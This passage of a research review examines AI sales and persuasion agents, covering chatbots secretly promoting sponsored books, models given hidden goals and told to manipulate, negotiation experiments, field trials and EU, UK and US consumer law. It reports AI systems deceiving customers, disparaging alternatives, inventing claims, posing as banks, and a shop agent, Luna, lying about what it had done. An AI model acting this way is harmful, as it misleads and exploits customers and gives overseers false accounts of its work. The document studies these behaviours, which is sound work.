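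The cash offer also shows how little was at stake. About two thirds of participants took $1 instead of a book that typically cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. People may be easier to steer when they don't much care which product they get. Participants did expect a real book when they made their choices. The researchers eventually paid them the book's price instead, but only learned that this would be necessary after collecting the data.

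Only about a third of participants had kept their book, so a drop of five percentage points means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds after learning that the chatbot had promoted it. Hardly anyone who had used the search page changed their mind, which suggests that readers resent promotion more when it comes from something that seemed to be advising them.

### How the chatbots sold the books

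Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics in the book descriptions from 1,207 persuasive conversations, and counted a tactic only if all three found it. The table shows how much more often each tactic appeared for one group of books than for the other when the chatbot had plain instructions to persuade.

| Tactic | What it involves | Difference in use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | Superlatives or emotional language that the catalog description doesn't justify | 96 points more for sponsored books |
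| Personalization | Linking the book to tastes the reader has mentioned | 65 points more for sponsored books |
| Embellishment | Plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalog can't confirm | 43 points more for sponsored books |
| Social proof | Using popularity as a reason to read the book | 33 points more for sponsored books |
| Fabrication | Claims the catalog shows to be false, such as an invented award | 3 points more for sponsored books |
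| Hedging | Caveats and warnings that dampen interest | 55 points more for other books |
| Flat description | A few dull words that give no reason to read the book | 42 points more for other books |

For each conversation, the researchers calculated how unevenly the model had used each tactic, then tested whether this predicted the reader's choice. Readers were 20.9 points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the model hedged about all the other books and none of the sponsored ones than if it hedged equally about both groups. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for personalization. Strong praise had no clear association with the reader's choice.

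Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. That may be right, but this analysis was a poor test of praise because nearly every conversation contained it, leaving few without it for comparison.

The researchers also didn't assign the tactics at random. A reader who chats happily about her favorite novels gives the model more material for a personalized pitch and may also be more open to suggestions. Human coders agreed least on flat description, one of the two strongest predictors. A stronger test would tell some of the chatbots not to hedge and keep their other instructions the same.

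When told to hide their persuasion, the models described the other books more fairly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personalization from 65 to 33. Descriptions of sponsored books went from being 67 words longer than the others to 29 words longer. These and other measured differences in wording statistically account for more than 90% of the gap in success between open and concealed persuasion. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was still about 14 points higher with concealed persuasion than with neutral placement.

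Fact-checking would catch little of this influence. "A novel about two sisters in Ohio" could be an accurate description, and it contains none of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count. It steers the reader only because the book next to it gets an enthusiastic paragraph. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare how the agent describes different products and know which of them it was paid to promote.

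### Investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third discussed public policy, and the others did one of two tasks closer to buying something.

In the investment task, 3,309 people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. The model tried to get them to shift money towards one of the funds. They then divided the money again and could stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their final strategy. In the supplement task, 3,189 people chose between two invented remedies for poor sleep, digestion or inflammation. One remedy was stronger but had more side effects or unknown risks, and the other was gentler. Participants could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

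As in the policy task, some people read one-sided cards. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told either to use manipulative cues or to avoid deceiving anyone. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Read cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further towards a fund they already favored | 17% | 42% | 49% |
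| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus money on their strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Moved much further towards a supplement they already favored | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model strongly influenced how people divided the imaginary money. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people could explore the technical details more deeply in a conversation than with cards, so some of the effect may have come from ordinary explanation.

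The bonus results are harder to interpret as harm. People bet the money on the strategy they had chosen, so even someone who had rejected the model's advice could invest. Investing was also a reasonable bet. In the American version, the dollar could become $2, stay the same or fall to 50 cents, so investing would lose money on average only if a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise.

The model made no detectable difference in the supplement trial, the task most like a sale. One reason may be that the cards in this task were unusually persuasive, quoting invented focus-group reviews such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Another may be that participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other tasks did, perhaps because its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

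Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict influence. Their best evidence comes from the policy task, where the rate of cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but its influence didn't clearly increase.

In the other two tasks, however, the instruction to manipulate did have an effect. It got significantly more people to switch supplements and strengthened existing preferences more in both tasks, though it had no clear effect on what people did with their bonus. Nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so the cues may not have caused the differences. The instruction could also have made the model livelier, and people rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable about supplements (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78).

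Participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. In the supplement task, for example, they were more willing to spend their bonus, but their preferences strengthened less. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country use rating scales and spend small bonuses rather than how susceptible they are to AI.

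AI has had more success at persuading people to donate money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

### Haggling with a model

In *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) had people negotiate over a phone plan with a software agent acting for the seller. The agent got better prices for the seller when it used a language model to write its offers than when it did not. Vahidov and Carbonneau had assumed that language models show emotional intelligence and that this helps in a negotiation. Their result fits that assumption, but the language model's more fluent writing or more direct replies to the customer could also explain the better prices.

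*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) compared competitive and collaborative negotiating styles in a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The chatbot played the buyer, while business students in two experiments and professional negotiators in a third played suppliers. The competitive chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. Those who faced the competitive chatbot tended to match its insistent and intimidating language.

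This resembles the pattern in the MIT tournament, where warm agents got slightly worse terms in most of their completed deals but left their counterparts more satisfied overall. The finding is also some of the best evidence that an agent's manner affects the price a person accepts. However, a competitive approach includes tougher demands as well as a colder tone, and the experiments can't show how much of the discount came from each. Research on human negotiators is also mixed. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes one study in which warmth hurt a negotiator's economic results and another in which displays of positive emotion helped close deals and win concessions.

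People may also bargain differently just because they know the other side is a machine. Fu, Hanaki and Wang tested this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), with 78 participants at the University of Osaka playing a game without conversation. The first player proposes how to divide 100 points between two players. If the second player refuses, she makes a counteroffer, but by then points are worth 40% less to the first player and 60% less to her. If he refuses, the points lose value again and he makes a final offer. If she refuses that, both get nothing.

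A third of the participants played against each other and the rest against GPT-5.4. People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the model. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people, but only 9 of 130 to the model. A buyer might similarly feel less obliged to be fair to a shop's chatbot than to a shop assistant.

People were no more likely to reject a low offer from the model than one from a person, though. They accepted 86.0% of the model's opening offers below 50 points and 85.3% of people's. The model nearly always offered 40, and the second player could not do better by refusing. Even if she demanded all 100 points in her counteroffer and got them, they would be worth only 40 to her by then. The few people who refused were giving up points to protest against an unfair offer.

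In another version of the game, the model's points could count towards a participant's payment, and acceptance of its unfair offers rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues think people were reluctant to hurt whoever might benefit. If so, a shop could make customers more willing to accept its offers by reminding them that its chatbot bargains for a small family business. But participants knew only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. Some may have accepted because they hoped to receive those earnings, or because their own points now had only a 50% chance of counting.

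Fu and colleagues also review earlier experiments on bargaining with machines. In one, by Shen and Jin, people responding to imagined negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. A high opening price might therefore be more convincing from a chatbot than from a human seller, although none of these haggling experiments tested this by varying the opening price. In another experiment, by Chen and Huang, people played retailers negotiating with AI suppliers, and the results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only offers. Conversation may have helped the retailers protect themselves, much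 as it helped uninformed buyers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' simulations.

### Whether people notice

Most readers in the book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. After they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues asked whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favored. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion condition reported any, and 14.6% did when the chatbot concealed its aim. Those who did were usually right about which books. On average, 80.1% of the books they named in the persuasion condition were sponsored, as were 68.0% in the concealed condition. Among the few search users who suspected something, an average of 24.4% of the books named were sponsored, little better than guessing.

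The researchers combined both questions into a detection score. It is the share of the books a person named that were actually sponsored, or zero if the person noticed nothing. The average score was 2.9% for search, 3.6% for chat placement, 17.9% for persuasion and 9.5% for concealed persuasion.

With labels and a warning, the average score was still only 35.1%, but this doesn't show that most people overlooked the labels. The question was about bias, and a reader could see the labels, regard them as ordinary advertising and honestly reply that the chatbot wasn't biased.

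People's choices are better evidence. With labels and a warning, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the two groups took part in separate experiments in different weeks. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than one that described every book neutrally. This is a problem for laws that rely on disclosure, which a later section discusses.

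A label identifies the promoted book, but the models used almost the same tactics with labels as without, and occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. Readers also can't learn from the label that the chatbot describes the unlabelled books less favourably than they deserve.

Shoppers may do better by changing what the model writes. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested ways for users to avoid sponsored recommendations, and reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The most effective short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. The test involved no human buyers, and shoppers would have to make such requests habitually, since most people in the book experiment never suspected they needed protection.

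People in the DeepMind experiments weren't very suspicious either. Those who discussed investments with a model that was secretly promoting one fund rated it 3.56 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and 3.80 for putting their best decision first. When the model had instructions to manipulate them, the ratings were 3.47 and 3.82. The supplement model scored below 3 on both questions, but people rated it poorly on nearly everything else too, so they may have found it unhelpful without suspecting a hidden aim.

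In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice by showing 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to false authority, apparent commercial motives, intrusive questions, overconfidence and baseless agreement. They were more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or to treat them as normal chatbot behavior, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. Some people who recognized a manipulative reply accepted or preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

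These participants had an easier task than real customers, who see only one reply and have nothing to compare it with. Customers would be especially likely to miss the extra 67 words that Salvi and colleagues' chatbots wrote about each sponsored book, because people expect chatbots to be wordy.

Subtle manipulation may be less effective, however. In the book experiment, the more blatant chatbot was more successful. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on manipulative website design, by Luguri and Strahilevitz, with a different result: subtle designs more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. People in the book experiment may have been less wary because they would lose nothing by choosing the wrong free book.

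### What buyers felt

These experiments provide little evidence about buyers' emotions. Salvi and colleagues asked readers how satisfied they were. Those who had used any version of the chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who had used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. Akbulut and colleagues counted the model's appeals to fear and guilt in the policy task, but they asked participants only whether they had enjoyed the conversation, not whether they had felt afraid or guilty.

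An appeal to guilt in a transcript therefore shows only what the model attempted. It might have made the buyer feel guilty, annoyed her or had no effect, and each would suggest a different explanation for what she did next. Researchers can collect this evidence, as Meshi and colleagues did by having shoppers rate their feelings at every turn. Even a few questions at the end can reveal differences. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, where a model helped people negotiate with each other, average satisfaction with the agreement was 5.64 out of 7 with the model's help and 4.90 without it. That comparison includes only people who reached an agreement, so it omits anyone unhappy enough to walk away.

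How people feel about a chatbot matters more if they might deal with it again, but nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. Herold and colleagues' competitive chatbot got a better price from suppliers, but they were then less eager to deal with it again, so the firm using it could lose more than it gained over several contracts. A chatbot that recommends books might become more persuasive as it earns a reader's trust over months, or the reader might stop using it after it pushes too many bad books.

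The small stakes could also bias the results in either direction. Nobody in the book, investment or supplement experiments spent their own money. People would probably take more care over a laptop or a pension than over a free book, which should make them harder to steer. But Salvi and colleagues promoted books at random, while a real advertiser could match its products to each customer and would have far more reason to refine its pitch. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has registered an experiment closer to ordinary trade, in which participants with different amounts of AI help bargain with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

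## Evidence from live shops and real trades

Companies were using bots to sell to real customers before language models became common, and some have let researchers randomly choose which customers deal with one. In these field experiments, customers spend their own money and have no reason to please a researcher.

### Sales calls from a bot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, ran an early experiment of this kind at a financial services company. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a tightly structured sales call about renewing a loan from either a bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't reveal they were bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

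Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the journal publisher's announcement, reports that some bots disclosed that they were bots only after the conversation or after the purchase. Later disclosure reduced the loss of sales, but customers who find out after buying can't consider it when deciding whether to buy.

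*Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's reanalysis, describes the offer as a 24-hour promotion. If so, both the bots and the human sellers were using a deadline, and the experiment compares how well it worked for each.

These bots predate modern language models, and the penalty for disclosure was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so the penalty may have shrunk since 2019. The sponsorship labels in the book experiment had much less effect, but they disclosed who was paying for a recommendation, not that a machine was making it.

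AI callers did worse when they asked for something less welcome. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found AI substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay overdue consumer loans. On the first call they answered, 21% fewer borrowers promised to repay if the caller was an AI. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, borrowers first contacted by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The simulated debt negotiations described earlier ended with an agreement, so they couldn't show whether a debtor would keep it.

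### A chatbot for shoppers' questions

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a generative AI chatbot at a large cross-border shopping platform. The experiment included 44,614 customers who contacted the platform in September or October 2023 with a question before buying. Two thirds got the chatbot, which could answer in any language. The rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

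The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, or 27 cents per customer, because more people bought something. Out of every 1,000 people who asked a question, about 60 made a purchase without the chatbot and 73 with it. Buyers' average spending didn't clearly change.

Some of the gain could reflect annoyance at the automatic message, so Fang and colleagues also describe comparisons with human agents. The chatbot did about as well as the human agents. Customers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

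A chatbot could also sell more by misleading people. To check for this, the researchers tracked returns for a year and counted how many of the rated orders got four or five stars. Neither measure got worse, and ratings may have improved slightly.

This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a fair amount of bad selling. Only 13 of the 73 purchases were extra. If customers normally returned 4% of orders but returned the extra ones twice as often, the overall return rate would rise only to about 4.7%, a change too small to detect with roughly 3,000 buyers. The average buyer also spent only about $27, and many people would rather keep a disappointing purchase at that price than send it abroad.

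The platform's AI tools generally had larger effects on customers who had bought little there before. These customers may have needed more help or been easier to persuade. The chat transcripts might have shown which, but the platform withheld them for confidentiality and privacy reasons. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of information from those of persuasion. One of them worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

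### A trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a sales agent called Javo, run by the company that operates it. Benjamin Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the company's founder and chief executive. He does not claim that the trial had independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval. Many of the websites in the trial came through his network of clients and agencies.

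Javo is a language model further trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, including shops, hotels and services, were randomly assigned to see no agent, Javo, or an agent that used GPT-5.2 with the same interface and safeguards. On 20 of the sites, a fourth group could chat with the site's own staff.

Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (margin of error 5.1% to 14.9%). About 8% of visitors used the chat. Among them, the share who ordered, booked or became a qualified sales lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Javo roughly matched human staff, at 11.26% against 11.20%, and cost 6 cents per conversation instead of $3.40.

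Both AI agents identified themselves as AI in their greeting, and Javo still matched human staff, although such a disclosure had greatly reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' 2019 study. But Luo and colleagues' bots phoned people, whereas visitors who disliked bots could ignore the chat window.

Javo had also beaten the best general-purpose model on the SalesLLM benchmark, by 7.01 to 6.21, so in this case a lead with simulated customers carried over to real ones. A version of Javo trained without what Tannenbaum calls "constraint data" did no worse on the benchmark, scoring 7.13, but its success rate on a separate test of retail customer service fell from 73% to 58%. A company that chose its agent by SalesLLM score alone would therefore have no reason to keep the constraint data.

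Some of the trial's figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 but only 10.0% higher than with no agent, which implies that adding the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%. The difference between the two agents is also surprisingly large, since they could affect only the visitors who used the chat. A 21.6% advantage with those visitors would raise total revenue by 16.9% only if chat users accounted for more than three quarters of revenue, or if Javo also sold them much more expensive products. Tannenbaum had expected a difference of 1% to 4%.

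His plan also allowed Javo to do up to 10% worse than human staff, while the results use a limit of 7%. Javo passed under either limit because its worst plausible shortfall was 5%, but registering a study in advance is meant to prevent such changes.

### Limits on returns, complaints and false claims

Tannenbaum counted a sales gain as a success only if the agent also stayed within limits on harm to customers.

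| Measure | Limit for Javo | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 0.5 points above no agent | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 0.5 points above no agent | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.05 above no agent | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Agent messages with unsupported claims | 1% | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Agent messages with false scarcity, false urgency or invented social proof | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |
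| Unauthorized offers | None | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |

The last three rows come from human auditors, who read 2,000 conversations from each AI agent without knowing which agent had written them. They compared the agent's claims with the site's data for that day. For example, if an agent promised to deliver a sofa in three days and the site's data gave four to six weeks, the claim was unsupported. This check improves on Fang and colleagues' experiment, which had no transcripts.

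The limits are fairly loose, however. A typical Javo conversation had eight messages. If four of them were Javo's, a 1% limit would allow an unsupported claim in one conversation out of 25. At Javo's actual rate, it would be about one in 170, or roughly 2,700 claims over its 452,000 conversations. In the audited sample, about one message from Javo and three from GPT-5.2 used false scarcity or similar tactics, too few to say which agent was better.

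The complaint rate covers all visitors, including the 92% who never used the chat. If people who chat normally complain as often as everyone else, their complaints could quadruple before the overall rate rose by 0.05. The limit on pressure tactics also doesn't cover agents that kept pushing after a clear refusal, although the auditors had a label for this.

The refund figures weren't final either. Tannenbaum's revenue figures subtract refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended on September 30, but the paper appeared on October 20, ten days before that period ended. Most orders had been placed long before then, so the missing refunds probably matter little for total revenue. The cancellation data may be less complete, because people who book a hotel months ahead can often cancel until shortly before they arrive.

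### Trades between colleagues' agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to bargain. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

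Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees carried out the deals from only one run, and they didn't learn which until after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus runs, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model. The evidence that Haiku put people at a disadvantage comes from agreements over real belongings that were never carried out.

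For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Someone who made five trades would be about $13 worse off with Haiku than with Opus. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku.

The participants didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Participants had seen the results of all four runs, so they had a better chance of noticing than ordinary shoppers, who see only one.

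Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be due to chance.

That adjustment may remove part of the effect being measured, because a high asking price is an aggressive tactic. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may have owned better things. Herold and colleagues' experiments, in which a competitive chatbot won bigger discounts from people, are stronger evidence about bargaining style.

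One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It told the seller of a broken folding bike that it had walked until its boots had holes in them, pretended to wipe away a tear, and got the price down from $75 to $65. When the seller's agent ran on Haiku, the same buyer got the bike for $38. The seller's model may have mattered more than the sad story, though one bike is too little evidence to be sure.

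### Help or pressure

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot about a $60 suitcase. In one case, the chatbot correctly tells her that the suitcase meets her airline's size limit. In another, it tells her that only two are left, when the warehouse has 400. She buys the suitcase and keeps it both times, so the shop's records show the same sale at the same price, with no return.

Field experiments mostly rely on records like these. Anthropic had the full conversations from Project Deal but analyzed prices and satisfaction, not tactics. Chen's matchmaking data include conversations and payments, but nobody randomized what the agent said. Tannenbaum's auditors looked for false claims and pressure, but their categories would not cover the uneven descriptions the chatbots used in the book experiment.

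A better experiment would randomly assign customers to a chatbot that only answers questions or one that also tries to sell. If both raised sales equally, the information would explain the gain. If only the selling chatbot raised sales, researchers would need its transcripts and records of the shop's stock, prices and permitted offers at the time to see whether it had recommended suitable products or invented reasons to buy quickly.

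They would also need a better measure of regret than ordinary returns. A few weeks after the purchase, the shop could show a random sample of buyers the alternatives and their prices, then offer them a free, effortless return. If the selling chatbot's customers accepted more often than other buyers, some of its extra sales were probably mistakes. Even this would miss people who were happy with a product but had paid more than they needed to.

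### Misleading agents already in use

Some deployed agents have misled customers, and the clearest cases involve deliberate deception by the companies using them. Sixth Tone's *Authorities Target Loan Agencies Over AI-Driven Phone Harassment* describes an investigation by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV into agencies that bought people's personal data and used AI systems to phone them. When the AI detected certain keywords, it posed as a bank or a reputable lender. The system then graded each person from A to F as a prospect, and staff called those with the best grades.

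Shine's *AI-powered scam calls exposed* covers another CCTV report, about companies whose bots imitated human voices to promote courses, dental care and gym memberships. The companies' software could make 100,000 calls a day, so a trick that worked on one person in a thousand would still fool 100 people daily.

Other cases look more like mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Nothing suggests that the airline intended the error, but it could mislead a customer deciding whether to pay full price as badly as a deliberate lie would.

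The company Andon Labs put an AI agent named Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about what it had done at the store. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it does not.

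Agents can also be too soft on customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit. At Luna's shop, customers often pressure the agent. A staff member quoted in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* said that the most consistent thing customers do is try to haggle with Luna for a discount.

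None of these cases involves an appeal to guilt or feigned sympathy, tactics that appear often in the simulations. They may be rare in real shops, but they are also less likely to be reported. Moffatt could point to a promise the airline had broken, while a customer who bought something because a chatbot made her feel guilty has much less evidence to show a tribunal or a journalist.

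## Consumer-protection risks and the law

A customer who buys something out of guilt may have a legal complaint, but she needs to know which rule the agent broke and be able to show what it wrote. Consumer law in the European Union, Britain and the United States is fairly strict about false claims but much more lenient about influence that doesn't depend on them.

### What customers can lose

Overpaying is hard to notice. The student who pays $485 for a laptop she could have had for $450 has the laptop she wanted and no reason to suspect a problem. Someone who buys something she didn't want will usually realize it later. In the EU and Britain, she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but American federal law gives no such general right. Cancelling would do little for the student because she would have to give up the laptop to recover $35.

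An agent can also take advantage of distress or loneliness. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on a person's situation, because money worries or exhaustion can change how anyone responds to sales pressure. Customers often explain why they need something, so a selling agent may learn about these problems without asking. Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that an assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and past purchases could learn far more.

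Hidden sponsorship can harm a customer who pays a fair price for a decent product, if impartial advice would have led her to a better one. It also takes sales from competitors who didn't pay for promotion.

A customer with a weaker agent can get a worse price without any misconduct by the seller, and the participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when this happened. Zhu and colleagues warn that better deals for people with better models could reinforce economic disparities.

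Cost estimates cover all unfair online practices, so they don't show how much AI agents contribute. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from European consumer groups, puts the financial harm in the EU at €7.9 billion a year or more. The European Commission estimates that its latest proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in harm a year, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, but that figure includes the value of consumers' lost time.

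### The main laws

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair selling |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulative AI that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
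| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Would replace the directive and add rules for digital markets |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Rules on unfair selling in force since April 2025 | Much the same practices as the EU directive |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | Unfair or deceptive business practices |

The EU directive bans a list of practices regardless of their effect. Other misleading or aggressive practices are unlawful if they are likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A catch-all rule prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' behavior.

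Courts judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In the *Compass Banca* case in 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that this consumer can have cognitive biases, but a challenger must still show that the practice was likely to distort the consumer's decision. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, courts consider an average member of that group instead. The directive recognizes vulnerability due to infirmity, age or credulity, and the British act also includes a person's circumstances.

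The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would turn the substance of the directive into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also prohibit businesses from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

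In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court first. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that these powers cover AI agents' conduct in the same way as human conduct.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Individuals can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws let them sue over similar conduct.

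### False scarcity and inflated prices

Inventing a buyer who is coming for the laptop at six o'clock clearly violates the EU blacklist, which forbids a business to rush customers by falsely claiming that a product will be available for only a very limited time. If the agent adds that this buyer has offered $470, it may also break a ban on giving inaccurate information about the market to get a customer to accept worse terms than normal.

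Britain has a similar ban on false time limits. In November 2025, the CMA opened an investigation into whether time-limited sales at the furniture retailer Wayfair ended when the company said they would. In the United States, the FTC can treat an invented deadline as deception. A 2022 report by its staff listed false low-stock messages and baseless countdown timers among manipulative designs.

Under the EU directive, even carefully worded, accurate information can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives people. A seller might therefore break the law by calling an ordinary product a rare opportunity without mentioning stock, as Choi and colleagues' simulated sellers could. However, a court could also regard the phrase as ordinary sales talk.

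Now suppose the agent says that the laptop normally sells for $900 and offers it at $620. If the shop has never charged $900, it has misled the student about the size of the bargain. EU law is more precise about advertised discounts and requires shops to state their lowest price in the previous 30 days. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that they must also calculate the discount from that price. If the laptop's lowest price in that period was $640, the shop can advertise a $20 discount but not a $280 one.

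The Commission's guidance excludes genuinely personal discounts from the 30-day rule, so the rule may not cover a price that an agent offers to a single customer. The general ban on misleading claims would still apply. Similarly, under the FTC's pricing guides in the United States, a bargain is false if the seller set an inflated price just to advertise a reduction from it.

None of these rules stops the shop from opening at $620 if it doesn't claim that anyone has paid that much. A high opening offer can still raise the final price, and warnings only partly protected most simulated buyers. But it would be difficult to ban high opening offers without banning haggling.

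### Sympathy and hidden promotion

Suppose the student writes that her old laptop died two days before her thesis was due and that she has been crying all morning. The agent says how sorry it is, then recommends a $150 data-protection plan she doesn't need.

The relevant EU rule concerns undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. A court would consider whether the shop knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the student's judgment, and losing a thesis might qualify. But in a 2019 case about the Polish phone company Orange Polska, the Court of Justice held that undue influence involves actively pressuring the consumer. A kind message followed by one recommendation may contain no pressure. The student would have a stronger case if the agent kept returning to the plan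 after she declined and told her that only a reckless person would risk losing another thesis.

The blacklist covers one appeal to guilt: telling a customer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk unless she buys. A complaint such as "I've spent an hour helping you, and now you're leaving?" isn't covered.

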